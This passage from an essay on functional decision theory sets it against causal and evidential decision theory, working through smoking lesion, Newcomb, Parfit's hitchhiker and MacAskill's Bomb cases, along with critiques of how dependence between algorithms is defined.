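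On the first answer, the agent imagines learning that her algorithm returns a given act and asks what she would then expect. If she learned that it returned "one box", she would be 99% confident that she lacked the gene, so she would take one box even against the gene reader. If she learned that it returned "smoke", she would expect to have the lesion, so she would refuse to smoke. Bentham's Bulldog calls this updateless EDT, because it recommends the act that the agent would have expected, "at the start of time", to leave her best off. Yudkowsky and Soares can't accept the refusal to smoke, since they hold that smoking is the right choice.

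Murder Lesion, a case Soares and Levinstein take from the causal decision theorist James Joyce, shows how far the two theories can diverge. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Twenty percent of people have a lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Hitting the despot is worth 10, missing him is worth −30 because he takes revenge on the country, and not shooting is worth 0.

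Two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, since 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of the population shoot and miss, while 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 shoot and hit. An agent who uses conditional credence in the ordinary way therefore values shooting at 2/3 × (−30) + 1/3 × 10, or about −16.7, and does not shoot.

Soares and Levinstein say that the case leaves out how the lesion and the agent's decision function jointly produce her act. In one version they work through, people sometimes shoot or hold back automatically, whatever FDT recommends. They exclude those occasions from the calculation because the function's output doesn't affect them. On other occasions, the chance of having the lesion is still 20%, so the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. FDT recommends shooting, although people who shoot may be worse off on average than people who don't.

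Conditional credence doesn't always lead back to ordinary EDT, however. Much depends on what the agent imagines learning. In the model of the smoking lesion that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the lesion affects what people want. Someone with the lesion applies her decision function to a desire to smoke, and someone without it applies the function to a slight dislike of smoking. The agent can't tell which of these she is doing. She might learn either of two things:

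- "My own reasoning leads me to smoke." This is evidence that she has the lesion.
- "This function returns 'smoke' when someone wants to smoke." This is a mathematical fact about the function, and it is equally true whether she has the lesion or not.

If the agent conditions on the second statement, her credence that she has the lesion stays the same. She gains pleasure from smoking if she desires it and loses nothing if she doesn't, so she smokes. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that some functional decision theorists hope to build an evidential version of FDT by conditioning on logical facts. But they haven't formally defined probability conditional on a false mathematical statement, which the agent needs to evaluate any act that her function doesn't return. The first answer is therefore unfinished, though more promising than Bentham's Bulldog allows.

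#### Counting only effects on other algorithms

Bentham's Bulldog also considers a compromise in which the agent uses conditional credence, but only for the outputs of other algorithms. In the original smoking case, whether she gets cancer isn't the output of an algorithm, so she would ignore its correlation with her choice and smoke. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is the output of an algorithm, so she would take the correlation into account and choose one box.

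He then changes the smoking case so that an algorithm does the harm instead of the lesion itself. The algorithm checks whether the agent has the lesion, and if she does, it damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. If she learned that her own algorithm returned "refrain", she would expect the checking algorithm to have found no lesion and left her healthy. The compromise therefore recommends refraining. If the checking algorithm produces the same correlation between smoking and death as the original lesion did, the figures are again $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, although smoking still harms nobody.

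The example defeats the compromise but doesn't show that FDT must recommend refraining. The checking algorithm takes the state of the agent's body as input and doesn't model her reasoning about whether to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably draw a graph with an arrow to the checker's output from the lesion but none from the agent's decision function. On that graph, setting the function to "smoke" doesn't change the checker's output, so FDT recommends smoking.

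This answer depends on the graph being drawn correctly. The checker is an easy case because its task has nothing to do with the agent's reasoning. If the checker examined her brain and recorded some of the considerations that usually lead people to smoke, it would be harder to say whether an arrow belonged there.

#### Some other kind of similarity

If conditional credence doesn't determine subjunctive dependence, perhaps a measure of similarity between algorithms does. Bentham's Bulldog thinks such a measure would have to ignore irrelevant similarities, such as whether two people make similar jokes, without simply reflecting how often their final decisions agree. He doubts that any single measure could do both. In a footnote, he exempts algorithms whose outputs are perfectly correlated, but he thinks FDT gives no recommendation in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.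 MacAskill had already argued in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that, in most instances of the problem, FDT doesn't recommend taking only one box.

Soares and Levinstein concede that no full theory of similarity exists and say that FDT needs one to succeed, unless someone finds another way to specify it. In the journal version of their paper, they likewise say that a full specification of FDT requires a notion of similarity between algorithms.

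Bentham's Bulldog disputes not their claim about exact copies but their claim that the output of a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent should still vary with the agent's. They give no rule for working out how much it would vary.

Let *m* be the probability that the prediction would match whichever output the agent sets. In Newcomb's problem, she should take one box if *m* is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for EDT, so even a crude theory of similarity is enough if it gives her a reason to put *m* above that. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, she should cooperate only if *m* is above 5/7, and a crude theory might not settle whether it is.

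The agent can't simply take *m* from a predictor's track record. The gene reader is right about 99% of people, but if the agent has a 50% chance of having the gene, then *m*, the probability that his prediction would match whichever output she set, is only 50%.

Treating an imperfect predictor as an exact copy with random errors gives a value for *m* without a general theory. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in their formal model of Newcomb's problem, where a separate chance event makes the prediction accurate 99% of the time. This suits a predictor who follows the agent's reasoning faithfully but sometimes misreads the result. It is less suitable for a predictor who uses a simple rule of thumb that agrees with the agent on 99 problems out of 100. The rule gives a definite answer to each problem, and its overall record doesn't show whether that answer would have been different if the agent's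 had been.

Sometimes the difficulty lies in the description of the case instead. In the philosopher Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Soares and Levinstein describe two ways to model this:

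- Being a psychopath consists in being disposed to do things like pressing the button. It then depends on her decision function, so setting the output to "press" makes her a psychopath and kills her. FDT recommends leaving the button alone.
- Being a psychopath is a condition that partly controls her acts, as the lesion does in Murder Lesion. Setting the output to "press" then doesn't change her chance of being one, and FDT recommends pressing if that chance is low enough.

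Soares and Levinstein find the first model more natural. A theory of similarity between algorithms wouldn't settle which model to use, because the two models are based on different assumptions about what psychopathy is.

### Replies to the dilemma

A reader on LessWrong replied to Bentham's Bulldog that an agent can sometimes prove a dependence instead of estimating it. The reader imagines a prisoner's dilemma between two computer programs. The agent is in a red room and her twin is in a blue one. Her program is in the language C, and her twin's is in a language that differs from C only in exchanging capital and small letters. She reasons as follows:

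1. Assume that her program cooperates in her situation. There is then a complete record of the steps by which it does so.
2. Exchanging "red" and "blue" throughout that record gives another valid record, so her program would also cooperate in the blue room.
3. Translating a program from one language to the other never changes what it does, so her twin cooperates.
4. The same argument shows that if her program defects, her twin defects too.

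She can have mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so she cooperates. The argument doesn't use statistics or a measure of similarity, so the dilemma has more than two possible answers. But it works because the twins' programs are provably equivalent, and Bentham's Bulldog had already set perfectly correlated algorithms aside. The argument doesn't help with a brother who reasons in a similar way. The agent must also reason from an assumption about her program's output that will be false for one of the two acts, which creates further difficulties.

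Another reader agreed that it is unclear how to construct a graph of logical dependence but argued that "almost the same thing" is true of causal graphs. Pearl explains causation in terms of interventions, but it is hard to say what an intervention is without mentioning causation, so the reader called his definitions "fairly circular". A similar reply challenged David Lewis's approach to CDT, which asks what happens in the closest possible world where the agent acts differently. A defender of FDT can ask whether there is any fact about which world is closest, just as a critic can ask whether there is any fact about how one algorithm would vary with another.

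These replies are fair if the complaint is only that FDT relies on a notion nobody has fully defined. But people can test causal graphs even if they disagree about what causation is. Someone who doubts that barometers cause storms can force the mercury down on many days and see whether storms become more common. Nobody can make a mathematical function return a different value and see what happens to the functions that resemble it.

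Yudkowsky and Soares say their formula rests on "shakier philosophical foundations" than CDT's, because Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. Their formula takes the graph as given. They call working out the graph's structure perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and they are unsure whether Pearl's framework can solve it satisfactorily.

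## Deciding whether two processes compute the same function

An agent has to know which processes compute her decision function before she can draw a graph of logical dependence. MacAskill argues that there is no objective fact about which processes do.

### MacAskill's calculators

MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land. The foreign one shows a minus sign whenever the ordinary one would not, and leaves it out whenever the ordinary one would show it. The calculators are otherwise identical. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336. Whether they run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means abroad:

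- If "−" marks a negative number there too, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer, so it runs a different algorithm.
- If "−" marks a positive number there, and its absence marks a negative one, both calculators do the same sum and differ only in notation.

Nothing inside either machine determines what the sign means, so MacAskill concludes that a physical process runs a particular algorithm only relative to an interpretation of its inputs and outputs. He applies this to a predictor who simulates the agent in Newcomb's problem. Under FDT, she should take one box if the simulation runs her algorithm and both if it doesn't, and whether it does depends on the interpretation. He thinks the choice of interpretation is arbitrary, in which case FDT would give no definite advice even when the predictor runs a full simulation.

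A theory of physical computation might determine whether two processes compute the same function, but MacAskill expects that under most such theories, physical processes would run too many algorithms. The usual criterion is that a process runs an algorithm if its physical states can be mapped onto the algorithm's states, and several mappings may be possible. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's decision function, supposing that the function returned a different act would mean supposing a different economy as well as a different prediction. The value of the imagined outcome would then change for reasons unrelated to the boxes in Newcomb's problem.

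A reader replied that anyone who thinks an organism suffers because of the computations in its brain also needs a fact about which computation a process runs, just as FDT does. This gives other people a reason to want the problem solved, but the reply doesn't propose a solution.

### Same answers or same steps

The earlier distinction between functions and algorithms suggests two definitions of sameness. Under the input-output definition, two processes are the same if they give the same output for every input. The stricter definition also requires the same internal steps.

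Yudkowsky and Soares describe a decision as the output of "a fixed mathematical function", which suggests the input-output definition. On that definition, a predictor who reaches the agent's answers by a shortcut can still compute her function, but the answers have to agree over a range of problems. A machine that prints "one box" for everybody gives the same answer as the agent if she takes one box in the standard problem. But if the predictor's prize were $1 instead of $1,000,000, she would take both boxes, and the machine would still print "one box".

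Comparing steps excludes more accidental matches. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay suggested using the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation. Chalmers describes a computation as a system whose state has many components, with rules for how those components together produce the next state. A physical system runs the computation if it has parts that correspond to the components and would follow the rules from any starting state. By this standard, the economy would run the agent's computation only if it contained something like a full simulation of the agent's brain, which the reader thought very unlikely. But a predictor who takes shortcuts won't have the matching parts either, so FDT would ignore many predictors whose answers depend on how the agent reasons.

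As a practical test, another reader proposed that two calculators run the same algorithm if knowing what one displays helps someone work out what the other displays. The test is informative only when the answer isn't already obvious, but that is enough for an agent looking for copies of herself, since she doesn't know her decision while she is making it. The calculators can use different notation, because anyone who knows the convention can translate one display into the other.

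"Helps someone to work out" needs a restriction, or the test will count the gene in the earlier example as a copy of the agent, since her choice is evidence about the gene. We can require proof, as in the argument about the twins in the red and blue rooms. The agent can prove what her relabelled twin will do, but she has no such proof about the gene. The proof gives her the only fact she needs, so she doesn't have to decide whether the two programs are "really" the same.

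Bentham's Bulldog describes a puzzle that seems to arise even when two agents have been exactly alike. Someone who has been psychologically identical to him until now defects against him in a prisoner's dilemma, so he should defect too. But if he defects, the two are running the same algorithm, so he should cooperate. If he cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so he should defect.

The loop starts because Bentham's Bulldog treats the other player's act as settled while leaving his own open. If both players compute the same function from the same inputs, they can only both cooperate or both defect, and FDT recommends cooperating. If one cooperates and the other defects, something made their choices differ, such as a random event in one brain. Bentham's Bulldog anticipates part of this reply and asks instead what he has most reason to do given all the facts, including those he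 doesn't know. FDT has no ready answer to that, because those facts include his own function's output.

### A switch at an arbitrary point

For his other objection, MacAskill imagines a physical condition that makes people more likely to take one box and also determines whether there is money in the opaque box. The condition resembles the smoking lesion, so FDT treats the link between the choice and the money as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. This objection doesn't depend on how anyone interprets symbols.

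He then adds a person who looks at the condition, sees that it will lead the agent to take one box, and fills the opaque box for that reason. He expects FDT to recommend taking one box in this case, because somebody is making a prediction. But the person might understand what she is doing only partly, or not at all. Somewhere between a mindless mechanism and a sophisticated predictor, FDT's recommendation has to change. MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could determine which choice is right.

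One reader disputed the example, arguing that if the agent's decision has no effect on the condition, then someone who reads the condition is like the gene reader, and FDT recommends taking both boxes throughout. This objection moves the switch in FDT's recommendation to another point in the series, because FDT still recommends taking one box against a faithful simulation.

The same reader pointed out that sudden changes in advice are common. If the price of one hotel rises gradually while another's stays the same, a traveller will at some point switch hotels, and nobody considers this a flaw in expected utility theory.

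The comparison is fair if the dependence comes in degrees. Let *m* again be the probability that the prediction would match whichever output the agent sets. At *m* = 0.5004, taking both boxes is worth $500,600 and taking one is worth $500,400. At *m* = 0.5006, the figures are reversed. The advice changes, but an agent who slightly misplaces the boundary loses very little.

It is less fair if a process either runs the agent's algorithm or doesn't. A tiny change to the predictor might then raise *m* from 0.5 to 0.99, and the value of taking one box from $500,000 to $990,000. An agent who is unsure where the boundary lies can still raise her estimate of *m* gradually as predictors become more sophisticated. The advice she gets will then change without a large jump in value, but she still has no account of what the boundary is.

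### Pragmatic FDT

The writer of *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* doesn't try to define when two algorithms are the same. They count as equivalent for an agent's purposes if she can construct the equivalence. The writer calls the resulting rule p-FDT, or pragmatic FDT, and gives it four steps:

1. *Baseline.* The agent works out which act CDT recommends and what its expected utility is.
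2. *Search.* She looks for relabelling maps that probably hold between her own decision process and other parts of the world.
3. *Evaluate.* For each map, she finds the decision rule that would have the highest expected utility if adopting it also set the matching process in the world. She weights this by the probability that the map holds. If it doesn't hold, the world behaves as it does in the baseline and ignores her choice.
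4. *Adopt or default.* A map is "exploitable" if its best rule beats the baseline. She acts on the exploitable map with the highest expected utility, or does what CDT recommends if she has found none.

Pragmatic FDT starts from CDT because people mostly agree about what CDT recommends, whereas they still argue about EDT. It departs from CDT only where the agent finds an improvement.

#### The relabelling condition

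Let *f* be the agent's decision function and *g* the function that some other process computes. A relabelling map φ pairs the inputs of *f* with inputs of *g*, and the outputs of *f* with outputs of *g*. It must be invertible, so that one can translate in either direction. The two functions are *isomorphic* if, for every input *x* that the map covers:

φ(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(φ(*x*))

In words, answering the problem and then translating the answer gives the same result as translating the problem and then answering it.

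For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and reverses the sign of the outputs. The ordinary calculator displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, which φ maps to −7336. The foreign calculator displays −7336 for the same sum, so the condition holds. The agent doesn't have to know what "−" means in the foreign land. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, a simulation that prints its answers in French is as useful a match as one that prints them in English.

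The map can ignore physical detail. Every way of typing "2 + 2" counts as one input, and every "4" on the screen counts as one output, even though the atoms are arranged slightly differently each time. The map can also be partial. Two calculators can match on ordinary sums even if one has a key that the other lacks, or if someone breaks the first one. An agent playing against her exact copy shares every detail of its reasoning, but she needs the map only to establish that both will cooperate or both will defect.

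Without other restrictions, the condition is easy to satisfy. When a map covers only one problem, φ can pair the agent's answer with whatever the other process happened to do, so an agent could match herself with almost anything. The main restrictions are therefore that the map must be probable and exploitable. To exploit a map, she has to understand how a change in her decision rule would affect the world and her utility. The writer uses these requirements to answer the example of the US economy, since nobody has proposed a plausible map between a person's brain and the economy that the person could use.

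She must also be able to follow the rule that is best according to the map. Suppose a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if he seems certain to pay her later. He would be rescued if he appeared perfectly trustworthy, but he may not be able to appear that way. The best rule he can follow may be to make himself willing to pay by dwelling on his gratitude.

#### Finding and testing a map

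The writer thinks people already have the tools for judging whether two processes compute the same function, and lists six of them, roughly from the cheapest and most certain to the most expensive and least certain:

- The agent can match herself with an exact copy, a near-exact copy or a faithful simulation with hardly any checking.
- She can match identical code on two machines, as long as hardware faults, timing differences or numbers too large for one machine don't make the results differ.
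- She can match different programs that do the same job, such as two sorting methods or two chess engines that always choose the same move.
- She can match two processes over a limited range of behaviour. Rival firms' thermostats may share no circuitry, but both turn the heating on below a set temperature.
- If she can't look inside a process, she can give it many varied inputs and try hard to find one on which it differs from her own process. If she fails, she can provisionally accept a match over the range she tested.
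- If someone claims to be a predictor, she can check the track record, run randomised trials, and ask whether the claim fits what else she knows about the world.

The randomised trials can distinguish a predictor who simulates people's reasoning from one who reads their genes, which a track record can't do. Suppose an experimenter tells half of a group of volunteers, chosen at random, to follow the rule "take one box" and the rest to follow "take both". A predictor who simulates their reasoning should adjust to each person's rule. The gene reader would be right about only half of them, because the experimenter's assignments are unrelated to their genes. The trial changes which rule people follow, so nobody has to make a mathematical function return a different value. The results are evidence only about the volunteers, so the agent still has to judge whether the predictor treats her the same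 way.

The writer concedes that useful maps may be extremely hard to find and that an agent will often fall back on CDT. Two agents who differ in their ability to find maps may therefore choose differently in the same problem, and the writer considers both choices legitimate. An agent who assumed she could find every existing map could run into contradictions, for example if a map existed only if she didn't find it.

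In the standard cases, the advice is mostly the same as FDT's. The agent takes one box against a simulator and cooperates with her copy. She smokes in the smoking lesion problem and takes both boxes against the gene reader, because she can't construct a map from her decision to the lesion or the gene. In a stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but either would fail alone. If the agent and her copy would already hunt the stag under CDT, the map between them isn't exploitable, because it doesn't improve on the baseline.

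The treatment of extortion is less clear. The writer says that an agent will ignore the map and fall back on CDT when others try to extort her by predicting what she will do. But the writer also expects a CDT firm to pay a ransom and an FDT firm to refuse, so falling back on CDT may be what the extortionist wants.

### From nationality to full simulation

The writer accepts that the advice changes as a predictor becomes more sophisticated, and adds that it can change more than once. Each change happens when an exploitable map appears or becomes a different one.

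The predictor at the bottom of the range comes from MacAskill's essay and knows only whether the agent is Scottish or English. Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. The agent's decision doesn't affect her nationality, so it doesn't affect the prediction, and she takes both boxes. A Scot who does this gets the best possible result, $1,001,000, because the predictor expected her to take one box. The writer thinks a Scot who still takes one box has mistaken this predictor for a cleverer one.

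A reader of MacAskill's essay was less sure that a prediction based on nationality can't depend on the agent's choice. The reader supposed that perhaps 10% of Scots had read a certain fairy tale as children that shaped how they think about such problems. If an agent who had read it chose differently, the others who had read it might choose differently too. The reader conceded that a change in 10% of Scots might not be enough to change the prediction.

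The next predictor is a shrewd person with a good but limited instinct for how people will choose. The agent's reasoning is now really connected to the prediction. She would like to convey that she will take one box if the predictor is perceptive enough to see it, and both boxes otherwise. She can't easily convey this except to someone who knows her well, so the writer thinks she will usually take both boxes and the predictor will usually foresee it.

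Against a predictor who runs a full simulation, the map is obvious and she takes one box. If she can tell whether she is inside the simulation, however, her best rule is to take one box if simulated and both if real, which again gets her $1,001,000. But she and her simulation then receive different inputs, and the predictor is wrong about what the real agent does, so this is no longer Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor.

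### The rule in numbers

The writer gives no worked example, so the calculations below are an independent check. Let *p* be the probability that the map between the agent and the predictor holds, and let *q* be the probability the agent assigns to the opaque box being full when she calculates the CDT baseline.

CDT recommends taking both boxes, so the baseline is *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. If she takes one box, the box is full if the map holds, and full with probability *q* otherwise. Taking one box is therefore worth *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × *q* × $1,000,000.

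Read literally, step 4 compares these two figures. One box wins only if:

*p*(1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 > $1,000

| Prior probability that the box is full (*q*) | One box wins if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% or more | No value is high enough |

The last row is a serious problem. Suppose the agent is certain that the map holds and, because she expects to take one box, is 99.99% confident that the box is full. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and the baseline is $1,000,900, so she follows the rule and takes both. Since the map holds, she finds the box empty and leaves with $1,000. If she had expected to take both boxes, *q* would have been close to zero and she would have taken one under the same rule. The rule's recommendation depends on what she expects to do, as CDT's does in Death in Damascus.

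In the prisoner's dilemma, the problem arises at much more ordinary probabilities. Let *q* now be the baseline probability that the agent's exact copy cooperates. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting has a baseline value of 4*q* + 1, and cooperating is worth 3 if she is certain of the map. Under the literal rule, she should therefore defect whenever *q* is above one half, even though she knows that her copy will then defect too.

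#### Evaluating both acts under the map

The agent can avoid this by evaluating the baseline act in the same way as its rival. If she takes both boxes and the map holds, the opaque box is empty. The two values are then:

- One box: *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × *q* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − *p*) × *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The terms containing *q* cancel, so she takes one box whenever *p* is above 0.1%, whatever she expected beforehand. This agrees with the earlier threshold for FDT, since a *p* of 0.001 and a *q* of 0.5 give *m* = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold for *p* still depends on *q*, but it is never above one half, so an agent who is certain of the map always cooperates.

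The writer probably intends to compare both acts assuming the map holds, since the stated reason for cooperating with a copy is that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. Another possibility is to calculate *q* assuming the agent will follow CDT. A good predictor would then have left the box empty, so *q* would be low and the literal comparison would also favour one box. The four steps don't specify either correction.

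With the corrected comparison, the agent may act on a map that is very unlikely to hold. At these prizes, a one-in-five-hundred chance that the nationality predictor tracks her reasoning is enough to make her take one box. That may be the right gamble, but it means her advice depends on small probabilities that the writer's six methods can't measure precisely. In Step 2, she is supposed to look for maps that are probably true. A strict cut-off there would exclude such unlikely maps, but it would also bring back a sudden switch at an arbitrary point.

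Another weakness of the rule is that it considers maps one at a time. Suppose the agent gives a 2% chance to a map on which the prediction matches her choice and 1.5% to each of three rival maps on which it is the reverse of her choice. In all other cases, the box is full with probability 0.5. Considered alone, the matching map gives taking one box a value of $510,000, and each rival gives taking both boxes a value of $508,500, so she adopts the matching map. If she considered all four maps together, taking one box would be worth $487,500 and taking both $513,500. She should weigh the candidate maps against one another before choosing an act.

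### What the agent still has to suppose

The writer presents pragmatic FDT as a way to do without a theory of logical counterfactuals. Constructing a map removes the need to decide whether two algorithms are the same in some absolute sense. But in step 3, the agent still supposes, for each rule she might adopt, that the matching process in the world follows a corresponding rule. She will adopt only one of those rules, so the other suppositions are false. In a footnote, the writer accepts that the agent behaves as if she had a do-operator that sets both processes at once, but hopes that keeping the formalism fixed will stop the agent from following a false supposition to a contradiction.

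Some critics see a more basic difficulty than recognising copies. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that the problem of working out logical dependence is not well posed, so FDT's original formula can't be made precise. Yudkowsky and Soares had described the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". The criticism applies less to pragmatic FDT when the agent really can choose between decision rules and test how a predictor responds to each than when she has a single fixed rule and must imagine that it returned something else. Even if she has a correct map, a predictor can defeat her by rewarding agents who choose their second-best option, as jessicata admits.

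## Acting against what the agent can already see

In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without knowing what the predictor did. FDT is harder to accept when she does know. She still compares the consequences of each possible output of her decision function, but some of those outputs would have put her in a different situation from the one she can see.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to town if she will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. He can't force her to pay, but he can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The driver believes her promise and takes her to town, where she must decide whether to keep it.

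An agent who follows CDT keeps the money, since paying gains her nothing once she is safe. An agent who follows EDT also keeps it, because she already knows she is in town, and learning that she had paid would tell her only that she was $1,000 poorer. But an agent who knows she will reason in either way can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her in the desert.

Under FDT, the driver's judgement depends on what the agent's decision function returns for the observation "in town". Assume he rescues 99% of people who would pay and 1% of those who would not.

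- Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

She therefore pays, and would do so for any driver who is more than about 50.03% accurate.

When the hitchhiker evaluates refusing to pay, she imagines that she is probably dying in the desert, although she is standing in front of a cash machine. The formula allows this because an intervention on her function's output doesn't hold her observation fixed. Schwarz points out that FDT can therefore evaluate an act by considering only situations in which the agent doesn't perform it. If the driver were never wrong, the score for refusing would come entirely from the desert, where she has nothing to refuse. Schwarz concludes that FDT has to be about what would happen if her function returned "refuse", not what would happen if she refused, since it is trivially true that if she refused,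 she would refuse.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hitchhiker with a version of Newcomb's problem, which they credit to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box only if he forecast that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if she saw both boxes full. The agent now sees that both boxes are full.

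Under both CDT and EDT, she should take both boxes, since together they hold $1,001,000 and the second alone holds $1,000,000. Under FDT, she intervenes on her function's output for the observation "full". Her output for "empty" doesn't affect the prediction, so she can assume that she would take both boxes if the second were empty.

- Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
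- Take both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

A follower of FDT leaves the $1,000, although she can see that taking it wouldn't empty the other box. Followers of CDT and EDT rarely face this choice, because they usually find that box empty.

Most people think the agent should take both boxes here, but many also think the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the problems are equivalent, since in each the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 only if she would later give up $1,000. They suggest that people judge the cases differently because of their framing, or because refusing to pay means betraying a rescuer. The second explanation gives critics a reason to treat the cases differently, because if keeping her word to the driver matters more to the agent than $1,000, CDT also tells her to pay. The hitchhiker case supports FDT only for people who think she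 should pay even if she doesn't care about the driver or her promise.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off. Suppose a follower of EDT could put on a blindfold, and the predictor then forecast what she would choose while wearing it. She would face the standard problem, in which she takes one box and expects $990,000. Without the blindfold she expects $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it. A follower of FDT would pay nothing. This is a real problem for EDT, though a causal decision theorist can answer that the harm comes from a predictor who rewards people for how they would respond to the information, rather than from the information itself.

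### MacAskill's Bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which following FDT can be fatal. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will certainly burn her to death if she takes that box.

A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to forecast her choice. He put a bomb in Left if he forecast Right, and nothing there if he forecast Left. He makes a mistake only once in 10²⁴ cases. He left a note saying he had forecast Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor, so she can't gain a useful reputation by taking Left.

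Some retellings, such as *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, reverse the rule and put the bomb in Left if the forecast was Left. An agent disposed to take Left would then almost always burn, so FDT would recommend Right.

In MacAskill's version, suppose that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if she saw a bomb, and that she would take Left if it were empty.

| Her policy on seeing a bomb | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong |
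|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, pays nothing | Bomb, burns to death |
| Take Right | Bomb, pays $100 | No bomb, pays nothing |

Let *D* be the dollar loss that would be as bad for her as burning to death. Before she sees the boxes, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of *D*/10²⁴, and the policy of taking Right has an expected cost of almost exactly $100. If *D* were a billion dollars, the Left policy's expected cost would be $10⁻¹⁵. Left is better unless *D* is more than about $10²⁶. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, gives the same threshold and defends taking Left on that basis.

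An agent who thinks no amount of money could make up for any risk of burning to death would take Right under FDT too. But she would also have to refuse $100 to press a button that carried the same tiny risk.

MacAskill doesn't say what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, so a bomb would mean the predictor had made his rare mistake. The agent's response to a bomb would then not have affected the prediction, so under FDT she should take Right. The case is a problem for FDT only if the simulation saw a bomb, though critics can stipulate that it did.

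#### The objection

MacAskill's argument rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent can see the bomb, so she knows that she will burn to death if she takes Left and lose $100 if she takes Right.
2. Nothing she does now can remove the bomb.
3. An agent who knows what each of her acts would bring about should choose the one with the best result.
4. Losing $100 is better than burning to death.
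5. She should therefore take Right.

Someone might object that an agent should never be completely certain of what she sees. MacAskill answers that a similar principle would apply if she were nearly certain. Nobody disputes that losing $100 is better than burning, so defenders of FDT have to question another premise or argue that the case is too rare to matter.

### Whether rarity matters

An agent disposed to take Left will almost never see a bomb. One reader of MacAskill's essay compared the objection to calling people fools for boarding a plane that later crashed. Another compared it to a gambler who accepts excellent odds, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational.

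But the agent can still take Right, whereas the passengers can't get off the plane and the gambler can't withdraw the bet. Critics could agree that Left was a good gamble if she had to choose before the predictor filled the boxes, but they object to her taking it after she has learned that it will kill her. The Left policy does well on average because the case is rare, but that doesn't give her a reason to follow it once she sees the bomb.

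Several readers also thought that pairing a horrible death with a tiny probability confuses people's intuitions. One way to test this is to replace the bomb with a $1,000 fine and give the predictor a 1% error rate. The Left policy then costs $10 on average and the Right policy costs $99. FDT's advice looks less shocking in this version, but the same objection applies because an agent who sees the fine in Left must still choose between losing $1,000 and losing $100.

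If the predictor never makes mistakes, an agent who takes Left could not see a bomb. A reader of Schwarz's essay argued that many of the supposed counterexamples to FDT are contradictory for this reason. Schwarz replied that his own cases involve predictors who are very reliable but can be wrong.

### Whether the agent can affect the bomb

Heighn answers the claim that the bomb is already there by saying that the decision happens twice, in the agent's head and in the predictor's model of her. If the decision is "Left" both times, there is no bomb.

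This explains why the predictor rarely leaves a bomb for someone who takes Left. But if the agent takes Left while a bomb is there, her choice and the forecast must differ. She is in the one case in 10²⁴ where the predictor is wrong, so the usual connection between choice and forecast doesn't protect her.

#### The agent may be the simulation

Some defenders deny that the agent knows she will burn. If the predictor's simulation saw a bomb and had experiences just like hers, she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking Left harms nobody and causes the predictor to leave the box empty for the real agent.

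Her chance of being the simulation depends on what she is disposed to do. Suppose there is one simulation, and she considers herself equally likely to be any mind that sees the bomb.

- If she is disposed to take Left, the simulation sees a bomb every time, but the real agent sees one only once in 10²⁴ cases. She is almost certainly the simulation, so even an agent who counts only the effects of her act would take Left to save the real agent $100.
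- If she is disposed to take Right, the simulation and the real agent almost always both see a bomb. She has about a 50% chance of being real, so taking Left is far too dangerous.

This reply therefore supports taking Left only if she already expects to take it. It also requires the predictor to use a conscious simulation. Bentham's Bulldog stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious and says he knows that he is conscious. A defender answered that if the agent can use her consciousness to tell that she is real, the simulation differs from her in a way that could make it a poor predictor. Others suggest that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must also be conscious, but that is a strong claim for a decision theory to depend on.

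Schwarz rejected a similar reply about blackmail, that the person receiving the threat might be hypothetical. He said he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could change that.

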